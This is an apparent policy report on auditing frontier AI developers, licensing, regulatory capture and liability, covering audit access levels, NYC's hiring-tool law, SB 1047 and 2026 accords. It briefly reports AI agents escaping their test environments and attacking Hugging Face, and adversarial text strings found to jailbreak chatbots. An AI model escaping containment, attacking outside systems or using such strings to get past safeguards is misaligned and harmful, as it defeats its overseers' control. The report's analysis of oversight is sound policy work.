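Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), compared the kinds of access a company can give an auditor. With *black-box* access, the auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, as a customer does. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also inspect the weights and the calculations inside the model and train it further. *Grey-box* access is between the two and might include the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *Outside-the-box* access is the paper's term for access to the company's documents, code, training data and own test results.

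A model could learn from its training data how to make a nerve agent and then be trained to refuse questions about it. An auditor with black-box access who can't get round the refusals may report that the model lacks the knowledge. With access to the weights, an auditor can train the model to stop refusing and ask again. An auditor who can see the company's records may find that its own testers got the answer months earlier.

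Access to a model's internals also makes it easier to find weak safeguards. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the internal calculations of open models to find strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. Many of these strings also worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT.

Companies reasonably worry that an auditor might copy the weights or leak a training method. Casper and colleagues suggested that auditors could work on the company's premises, or through an interface that lets them analyse a model without downloading it. Even with deeper access, researchers cannot yet read a model's intentions reliably from its weights, and a small team may not be able to read all of a large company's files in a few weeks.

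### The Commerce Department's inquiry

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable and what part audits should play. It received more than 1,400 comments.

Supporters of mandatory audits argued that a company has a commercial reason to describe its products favourably, so outsiders need to check its claims. They also thought a voluntary scheme would miss the companies that most needed checking. Anthropic asked for a legal requirement that outside experts test models by attacking them before release, and for auditors who understood both the technology and its security.

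Opponents objected that nobody had agreed on standards to audit against and that there were too few qualified auditors. They also expected audits to expose trade secrets, burden small firms and give the public false confidence. The lack of standards was a serious problem, but auditors could check whether a company's published claims were true even without agreement on what the company should do.

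The best-known cost estimates came from Europe. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a typical high-risk AI product worth about €170,000, on top of €6,000 to €7,000 for following the rules. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft AI Act, calculated that a small company might have to spend up to €400,000. The researchers behind the cost study it used replied that most of the €400,000 was for setting up a quality management system from nothing, which many firms would not need to do. All these estimates concerned products such as hiring software, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of auditing a company like OpenAI.

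The NTIA concluded in March 2024 that the government should not rely on voluntary measures alone. It recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems where needed, and help write guidelines for auditors. These recommendations created no new duties for companies.

### A design for auditing frontier developers

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) set out the most detailed plan. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI audits. Some of his 47 co-authors worked for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. These co-authors might gain work or influence if audits became common.

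Brundage and colleagues wanted private auditors to verify what frontier developers say about safety and security, and to check their systems and practices against company policies, regulations and good industry practice. Governments would set minimum requirements and supervise the auditors. The researchers doubted that governments could hire enough specialists or adapt quickly enough to do all the auditing themselves, and preferred not to concentrate power over AI in one institution.

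The plan covers misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft and sabotage, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. It has auditors examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one system can mislead people about the rest. An auditor might approve a company's public chatbot and never see a more dangerous internal model, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. A company might also change a filter or add a tool the week after the audit, or protect its public service well but guard its model weights poorly.

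Brundage and colleagues defined four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and they gave one figure for the two highest levels together.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could detect | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Interface access to several versions of a model; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | $300,000–$600,000 | Already piloted |
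| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to model internals; logs, safety documents, past incidents; staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; differences between policy and practice | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and decisions; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
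| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. At level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At level 2, they reproduce some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use, but still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Level 4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, in which each side expects the other to cheat if it can. The group thought two rival countries might eventually need this much confidence to cooperate on AI safety.

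Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the leading companies. The price would not be a serious obstacle for those companies. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, the threshold for California's fullest duties. Finding qualified auditors and persuading companies to share their files would probably be harder.

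As of December 2025, practice fell well short of the plan. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They worked under confidential contracts, looked mainly at models and produced a single report that later changes to the system could make obsolete. Companies sometimes left the evaluators' names out of their system cards. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits.

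To keep findings current, they wanted slow-changing matters such as safety culture examined once or twice a year, new models and serious incidents reviewed as they arose, and the behaviour of live products monitored automatically. A finding would lapse when its assumptions were no longer true. Auditors would see the most sensitive files on company premises or on monitored devices. The AI Security Institute and Anthropic had also tried a system designed to hide the tests from the company and the model from the tester, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

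### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City already required audits of a much simpler kind of system. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that ranks or scores people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city.

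The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the *impact ratio* for women is 45% divided by 60%, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law leaves any response to the figure to applicants, journalists and lawyers.

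For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to job applicants, much as an applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and those without a qualifying tool don't have to publish anything. Outsiders could not tell which employers were exempt, which had interpreted the definition in their own favour and which had ignored the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance". The students might also have missed some documents, but applicants would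 probably have struggled to find those too.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law or knew it well. They found that the law defined covered tools and independent auditors so vaguely that employers, software vendors and auditors had to decide among themselves what it meant.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints from the public and had received two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, three-quarters of their calls about hiring tools did not reach the right department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

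Applicants can hardly complain about a tool they do not know the employer used, so complaints were a poor way to find offenders. Frontier developers are easier to identify because they are few and well known, and a law could name them or use a compute threshold. But a law that let each developer decide which of its models or activities the audit covered could fail in much the same way.

### Audit clauses in bills and codes

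In 2024, California came close to requiring audits of frontier developers. SB 1047, a bill by state Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. From January 2026, their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they complied with the law.

The auditor would have signed a report describing each failure to comply, suggesting improvements and assessing the company's internal controls. The company would have published a redacted version and given the attorney general the full text on request. The bill would also have prohibited auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations and required a state agency to write binding rules on auditor independence. It therefore specified much of what the NTIA's critics had said was missing.

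Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not single out the audits, but legislators were more cautious about them in later bills. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits only from 2030, and the final law dropped them. The law does have a disclosure rule on outside evaluators, but a company can meet it by truthfully reporting that it used none. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act also removed an audit requirement before the legislature passed the bill.

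A Michigan bill from June 2025, HB 4668, again proposed yearly audits by an outside firm. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip this step if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched for an evaluator early enough and failed to find one. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the field grow.

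### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI in general.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described its four layers of control:

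1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

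The first layer reflects that summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached systems outside their test environments. The accord applies during training, earlier than many proposals from 2023 would have.

The accord has no legal force. According to Duball, the White House announced no way to enforce it, and Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. A false promise could still matter in court, as California's suit against OpenAI suggests.

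On 3 December the administration met the companies and announced deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that by 31 December 2026 each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it planned to introduce its internal controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

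The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. That gives them time to prepare, and a good auditor might point out weaknesses in a draft. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking some of their own work. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it received no report for years.

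In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai complained that the accord did not define who was qualified to audit, what independence required or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and could gain from rules that favour accredited firms. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another working auditor also asked for rules, arguing that they would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The auditors' commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the remedies they propose, but the gaps they describe are real.

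None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings. A board committee that reads a bad report can demand changes, but customers and officials may never learn of it.

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among its signatories. The text published by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments and nine companies, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The declaration remained open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*), which may explain some of the difference.

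OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the American accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the American accord. Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call.

The signatories promised to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, subject to independent outside evaluation and those authorities' oversight. As written, this goes further than the American accord, under which companies write their own standards, but it requires little of a company in a country whose authorities have set none. Signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a common format, which would make it easier to compare companies' results.

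The promise specific to developers is weaker. They will support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could read this as permission to continue as before. Stanciuc reported that the declaration set no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it was too weak.

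### When the company pays its auditor

In most of these schemes the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that writes a harsh report may lose that client, and other companies may avoid hiring it. The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts that Andersen had failed to expose.

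Auditors' dependence on client fees could be a worse problem in AI because there are so few clients. A large accounting firm audits thousands of companies and can survive the loss of one. A specialist firm that earned its income equally from the six signatories of the White House accord would lose a sixth of it if one left.

Refusing payment does not completely remove the pressure on evaluators. METR has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it needs them to provide access, and OpenAI set the limits of its Hugging Face investigation. If a company stops inviting an evaluator, the evaluator has no audit to publish.

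One of several remedies reformers have proposed is *accreditation*, in which a recognised body would check auditors' skills and independence and could bar those who did poor work. This would fill one of the gaps Desai described and make it harder for a company to hire a friendly firm with no expertise. But it would not change who pays the auditors, and accredited auditors could still compete by being lenient.

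The EU's Digital Services Act has rules to limit auditors' financial conflicts of interest. The largest online platforms must pay for an audit every year, but they cannot hire firms that have recently done related consulting for them. The Act also bans fees that depend on the audit's result and requires platforms to change auditors after ten years at most.

Brundage and colleagues also wanted a public oversight board to audit the auditors. They modeled it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. That board inspects accounting firms' work and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. In 2023 its inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits may be lower. Still, poor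 work can remain common two decades after a reform, and without inspections the public might not have known about it.

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from an experiment with pollution audits in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) by Esther Duflo and colleagues. Factories there normally hired their own environmental auditors. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to those factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

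Auditors under the old system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the change in pay.

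A regulator could do something similar for AI by charging developers a fee and randomly assigning accredited auditors from a list. Repeating the measurements would be harder than reinspecting a chimney, because a second audit team would need the same version of the model, the same access and comparable skill. With few qualified firms, random assignment might also send a biology specialist to examine a company's computer security unless auditors worked in mixed teams.

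Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor only at level 3 and above. At the levels they thought achievable soonest, a developer could still pay its own auditor, subject to disclosure rules and, at level 2, rules on how much of an auditor's income could come from one client. They also called for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Until those exist, the objection still applies to most of the audits that companies can buy.

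The last remedy is *liability*. If investors, customers or victims could sue an auditor for a careless report, being lenient could hurt the auditor as well as benefit it. Too much liability could drive small firms out of the market, or lead auditors to write conclusions so narrow that nobody could rely on them. Brundage and colleagues suggested legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, but not those who are negligent.

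Liability gives developers more reason to want a thorough audit, because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quoted after the White House accord, called for "robust legal liability" alongside regulation. As introduced, California's SB 813 of 2025 would instead have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but it would also have given them more reason to choose a lenient certifier, so the state would have had to check the certifiers closely.

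## Licensing and a dedicated regulator

A developer can operate without an auditor's certificate unless the law requires one. Under a licensing system, a developer must meet a standard and get an authority's permission before doing something the law otherwise forbids, such as releasing a frontier model. Altman, Marcus and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley all supported some version of licensing in 2023.

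### Licences for training, internal use and release

Anderljung and colleagues described licences for two stages, wide release and development. To get a release licence, a developer would have to show that it met a set of safety standards. It would submit the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, evidence that the model reliably does what its developer and users intend, and the findings of outside experts. The conditions of release would depend on the risk, roughly as follows.

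| Assessed risk | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school biology questions | Nothing extra |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Limits on who may receive the weights; close monitoring for perhaps 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also help someone defeat them | Identity checks on customers; limits on fine-tuning; bans on some uses |
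| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably prevent | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | No release; protection from theft; possibly deletion |

Officials would refuse a licence outright only in the last case. Many frontier models would probably belong in the second row, because failing to find a capability in testing does not prove that a model lacks it.

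Since there is no model to test before training, a developer seeking a training licence would mostly have to show that it was fit to build one. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the developer prove it could protect the model from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before starting the run. They thought a release licence might not be enough on its own, because a model could be stolen or used internally before release.

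They did not design a separate licence for internal use, but one could apply between the end of training and the day most staff get access. The company might submit its test results, a list of the computer systems the model's agents could reach, and a plan for monitoring those agents. Such a licence could easily have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during the kind of test that an applicant would have to run. The training licence would have to include the rules for testing, such as how to isolate the agents.

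A government could license each model, as it does medicines, or each company, as it does banks. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing companies. This involves fewer applications and lets the regulator get to know a developer over several years, but a trusted company could still release a dangerous model.

Most proposals gave the licensing decision to a public agency. Guha and colleagues noted that the public can comment or take part in hearings when the American nuclear regulator considers a licence for a commercial reactor. An AI agency could do the same when setting general standards. But it would have to hear much of the evidence about a particular model in private, to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the agency was being too lenient.

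### Updates, withdrawal and open weights

Developers change their models often, so the law must specify which changes need a new application. If every change needed one, a company might have to wait for permission to repair a security flaw. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to let manufacturers of medical devices that use AI describe certain future updates in their first application and make them later without applying again. This does not extend to using the device on a different group of patients. An AI regulator might similarly allow repairs and better filters without a new application but require one for training that could add capabilities.

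An agency could withdraw a licence if the developer broke the licence's conditions, lied in its application or later discovered a serious danger. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off quickly, but every hospital or software company that relies on it would lose the service. Officials would be reluctant to do so much damage over a minor breach, so they would also need milder penalties.

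Anderljung and colleagues suggested naming offenders publicly and imposing fines. They would consider shutting a company out of the market for egregious conduct, such as repeatedly releasing models that caused billions of dollars in cybercrime damage while ignoring the regulator's instructions. Regulators can also punish individuals, as when American securities officials bar someone from serving as a director of a public company.

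Withdrawal is much less effective for a model with open weights. The agency could order the developer to take down the files and forbid businesses to use them, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded, so the decision to allow publication is close to final.

As a compromise based on the second row of the table, a developer could offer the model as a hosted service for a year and publish the weights if no severe risk appeared. This would give open models a route to approval, but competitors would probably have overtaken the model by then. A year of hosted use would also reveal little about what people could do after retraining the model, because the developer controls how customers may modify it.

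### Medicines, experimental aircraft and pathogens

Supporters of licensing often point to industries where it already works. Companies can sell a new medicine only after proper testing, and few people want to abolish that rule. The rule shows that a government can require sellers to prove a product is safe before they sell it, and that the industry can still make money.

The FDA approves a medicine, which has a fixed composition, for stated conditions that trials can measure. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses. Guha and colleagues pointed out that approval standards work best when they resemble real use, as crash tests resemble common road accidents, and that nobody knows all of a foundation model's uses when it is built.

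Drug approval is also slow. The FDA's median review took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, though researchers found that the agency may have saved time by accepting weaker evidence. An AI developer might replace a model before a ten-month review finished.

Experimental aircraft are a closer match for a training licence. In the United States they need a special certificate to fly, even for research, and they fly under restrictions that keep most of the danger away from the public. Anderljung and colleagues used this example to show that governments already regulate some research because it is risky in itself. The comparison fails on containment, because officials can keep an aircraft away from cities and nobody can copy it as quickly as an AI model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company over the internet when OpenAI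 believed it had contained them.

Pathogens resemble AI models more than aircraft do, because they can multiply and escape. The US Federal Select Agent Program already registers and inspects laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens, but it works from a list of known organisms. Nobody can list the dangerous models in advance, because developers learn what a model can do by building and testing it. A licence to *possess* a dangerous model would also be hard to enforce once thousands of people had downloaded it.

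These comparisons make a stronger case for licensing developers' security and procedures than for licensing models. Inspectors know how to check locks, staff records and computer access, but they have much less experience judging whether a general-purpose model is safe enough for the public.

### A new agency or existing ones

Altman and the two senators wanted a new regulator. The best argument for one is that no existing agency is responsible for all of advanced AI. The FDA can examine an AI tool for reading scans, and financial regulators can examine one for approving loans, but neither supervises a developer while it trains a model that might later do both. Specialists in frontier AI are scarce, and a single agency could gather enough of them to question a developer properly. Companies could also apply for licenses in one place.

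Guha and colleagues thought a new "superregulator" would be a mistake. They counted at least eight federal agencies with powers over AI, many of which understand their fields far better than newcomers would. By August 2024, the FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, the first in 1995. Congress would have to take powers from these agencies or make them share those powers with the new one, and either could lead to long disputes over who was in charge.

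*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), cites the Department of Homeland Security as a warning about creating a new agency. Critics, including some of the department's former officials, argue that creating it made it harder for agencies to work together. A new AI agency might also take experts from existing ones, because fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were choosing government jobs.

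The brief makes a good case against moving the regulation of hiring tools or medical devices to a new agency. It is less convincing about training and internal use, which no sector's regulator oversees. Congress could fill that gap by giving an existing department new powers, as the European Union did when it placed the AI Office inside the Commission. The department would need enough independence to refuse a politically favoured company.

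The United States already has one licensing power of this kind, the export controls that took two Anthropic models offline in June. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had demanded export licences after researchers found ways round the models' safeguards. An export licence covers the transfer of technology to foreigners, but a service with customers worldwide may be unable to run without one. Officials could act quickly under this power, but Congress did not design it for judging AI safety.

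Two other senators, Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, proposed a new commission in July 2023 that would license "dominant" technology platforms, including some that offered generative AI. Top executives would have had to certify each year that their company obeyed rules on matters such as privacy and competition. The bill measured dominance by monthly users and sales. Guha and colleagues noted that this test could miss important developers, since OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

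### How regulation can miss its target

Guha and colleagues argued that disclosure, registration and auditing, as well as licensing, suffer from a "regulatory alignment problem", by analogy with the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A rule may fail to reduce the harm that prompted it, which they called *regulatory mismatch*, or it may reduce that harm but damage something else people value, which they called a *value conflict*.

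Several members of the group had worked on the kinds of measures they were criticising. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had co-written the proposal for a national registry months before the brief, and Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang led the transparency index. Their objections were about feasibility, and they still wanted the government to act.

| Measure | How it could miss its target | What it could conflict with |
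|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Officials may be unable to verify what companies publish | Small firms' ability to afford compliance |
| Registration | Small but dangerous models may fall outside the criteria | Open research, which supplies much public knowledge of how models behave |
| Licensing | Nobody has good standards for a model without a set purpose, and foreign developers may ignore the rule | Competition and wide access to AI |
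| Auditing | Vague standards and auditors who depend on their clients may produce empty approvals | Frequent updates, which could each need checking |

Guha and colleagues used biological weapons as their main example of mismatch. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic, and the answers alarmed the organisers. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. Like Howard, they thought governments might achieve more by controlling the laboratories and materials an attacker would need.

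The overlap with Wikipedia shows that an alarming answer does not prove a chatbot has made an attack easier. The overlap is weak evidence about later models, which can do far more than collect facts from an encyclopaedia.

Protecting privacy can conflict with ensuring fairness. A law that forbids an agency to collect data on people's race protects their privacy, but makes it harder for the agency to check whether its software treats racial groups differently. Guha and colleagues wanted legislators to address such conflicts openly. If a law merely demands AI that is private, fair and accurate, companies and officials will decide which goal to sacrifice.

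The four measures also overlap. For example, American companies must "register" a pesticide, but the environmental regulator weighs its costs and benefits and can refuse to register it. A rule that makes a company wait for approval will have many of the drawbacks of a licence, whatever it is called.

The group made four recommendations:

1. Set up mandatory and voluntary reporting of harm and other serious incidents, perhaps with a simple register of models.
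2. Use independent auditors to check companies' claims, with a public body supervising the auditors.
3. Strengthen existing agencies instead of creating a superregulator.
4. Define terms such as "dangerous capabilities" and settle conflicts between goals, without assuming that engineers can do it later.

The first two would give officials information without requiring them to inspect every model themselves. They need fewer staff than licensing and are easier to correct. But incident reports come only after an incident, and the Hugging Face attack fell outside California's definition of a reportable one, which makes the fourth recommendation very important. None of the four would let officials stop a release, so anyone who thinks the first serious incident could be a catastrophe will find them too weak.

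### Whether licences protect large companies

Critics suspected from the start that the leading companies wanted licences in order to keep out competitors. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more, which economists call *raising rivals' costs*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a licence costs $20 million per model in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2% of it, while a newcomer with $50 million would spend 40%. If the newcomer would otherwise take $100 million a year in profit from the large company, a licence that kept it out would leave the large company $80 million better off in the first year. Delay has a similar effect, because a start-up has to pay its staff while it waits for permission to sell anything.

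Some evidence for this comes from other industries. Guha and colleagues cited an estimate that the median cost of bringing a new medicine to market was $1.141 billion. That figure covers research and failed projects as well as approval, so it greatly overstates the cost of the licence. Their evidence on licensed occupations is more direct but mixed. A 2015 White House report found that licensing reduced employment in the occupations it covered, while some studies of health care found that it improved the quality of service. Other research linked lobbying by doctors to a higher chance that a state would require licences in health care.

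Capture can also happen after a licensing law has passed. The regulator will need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the companies it supervises. Officials who hope to return to industry may avoid making enemies there. Anderljung and colleagues proposed waiting periods before officials could take industry jobs, regular staff rotation, independent experts, and a wide range of interest groups in rule-making. These measures would help, but waiting periods might also discourage specialists from joining the agency.

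Supporters of open models made the charge most forcefully. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of the industry. Meta published its models' weights and had an interest in defeating rules that might stop it from doing so. Howard had also warned that strict safety rules would concentrate power.

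Guha and colleagues, like Howard, compared open models with open-source software. OSS-Fuzz, a project that continuously scans such software for flaws, had found more than 30,000 issues. Guha and colleagues thought licensing might shut out many of the researchers who could do similar work on AI models. The analogy is limited because the maintainers of a program can fix a flaw and release a new version, but nobody can make every user of an open model install a safer one.

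In a June 2023 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised the further objection that licensing AI was neither feasible nor effective. Training would keep getting cheaper, so governments could not keep capable models among a few licence holders for long. Meanwhile, thousands of products would depend on the same few models, so a single flaw could affect all of them. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they recommended making society more resilient to misuse, partly through better defences, instead of trying to limit who has the technology.

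Their argument about falling costs is strong against a licensing system meant to last for decades, but weaker against one meant to delay the spread of a new capability by a year or two while defenders prepare. Whether that delay would be worthwhile depends on how much defenders could do in that time.

Supporters of licensing usually reply to these critics that a high threshold would exempt small companies, as Altman had wanted. The newcomer in the example above would pay nothing as long as its models stayed below the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller applicants.

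This deals with most of the harm to small developers. It helps less once a company grows large enough to challenge the leaders, because the company would then face the cost and delay of licensing for the first time. Many small companies also build their products on open models that others trained. These companies would not need a licence, but they would still suffer if the developer of a large open model could not get one.

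### What the companies said and did

Companies besides OpenAI supported licences in 2023. Microsoft published a plan to license both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. The number of organisations lobbying the US government on AI had risen from 30 in 2017 to 158 in 2022, according to the brief by Guha and colleagues.

In Europe, OpenAI argued for lighter rules. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had sent European officials a paper in September 2022 asking them not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", the company wrote, although people could use it in risky ways. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June gave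 foundation models separate duties instead of classing them all as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied, so it is unclear how much OpenAI's paper influenced the text.

These positions do not strictly contradict each other, because Altman asked the Senate to license future systems, while the European dispute was about products already on sale. But the difference was convenient for the company, which was offering to accept strict rules later while resisting milder ones that would have applied sooner.

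When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to copy what Cruz called the EU's heavy-handed system of prior approval. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". The question was loaded, since the AI Act does not require prior approval for general-purpose models. Still, Altman had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate two years earlier, and he did not defend the idea this time. OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to protect AI companies from state laws.

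This reversal counts against the simplest version of the capture theory. If OpenAI had wanted licences mainly to keep out competitors, it would have had even more reason to want them in 2025, when cheap Chinese models were challenging its lead. Altman may have come to worry more about delays to his own products, or he may have adapted to a new administration that disliked regulation. OpenAI may also never have expected its 2023 proposal to become law, but gained goodwill by making it. The public record does not settle which explanation is right.

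By 2026 the industry was openly divided. Leading the Future, a political group that wants a single, light set of national rules, raised $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards. That year, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself asked for monitoring and incident reporting, neither of which would require a company to get permission before releasing a model.

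In September, the leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). A company that wants everyone to slow down has good reason to support binding rules, since it would lose ground by slowing down alone. After the November elections, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, advised companies to check that their voluntary commitments matched what they were telling Congress and regulators, which suggests that inconsistency had become a legal risk as well as an embarrassment.

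### Liability after harm

The main alternative to licensing is to let companies release AI systems without a license and make them pay for the harm they cause. Under the ordinary law of *negligence*, a victim must show that the company owed a duty to take care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the damage. Under *strict liability*, which the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023, the victim would not have to prove carelessness.

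An American judge, Learned Hand, gave a well-known test of reasonable care in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose a company could spend $5 million on better monitoring and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The monitoring would reduce the expected loss by $10 million, so the company should pay for it. If the company expects to be sued for the full damage, it has a financial reason to buy the monitoring even if no official requires it. The company also knows its own systems better than an agency would, and nobody has to wait for a permit.

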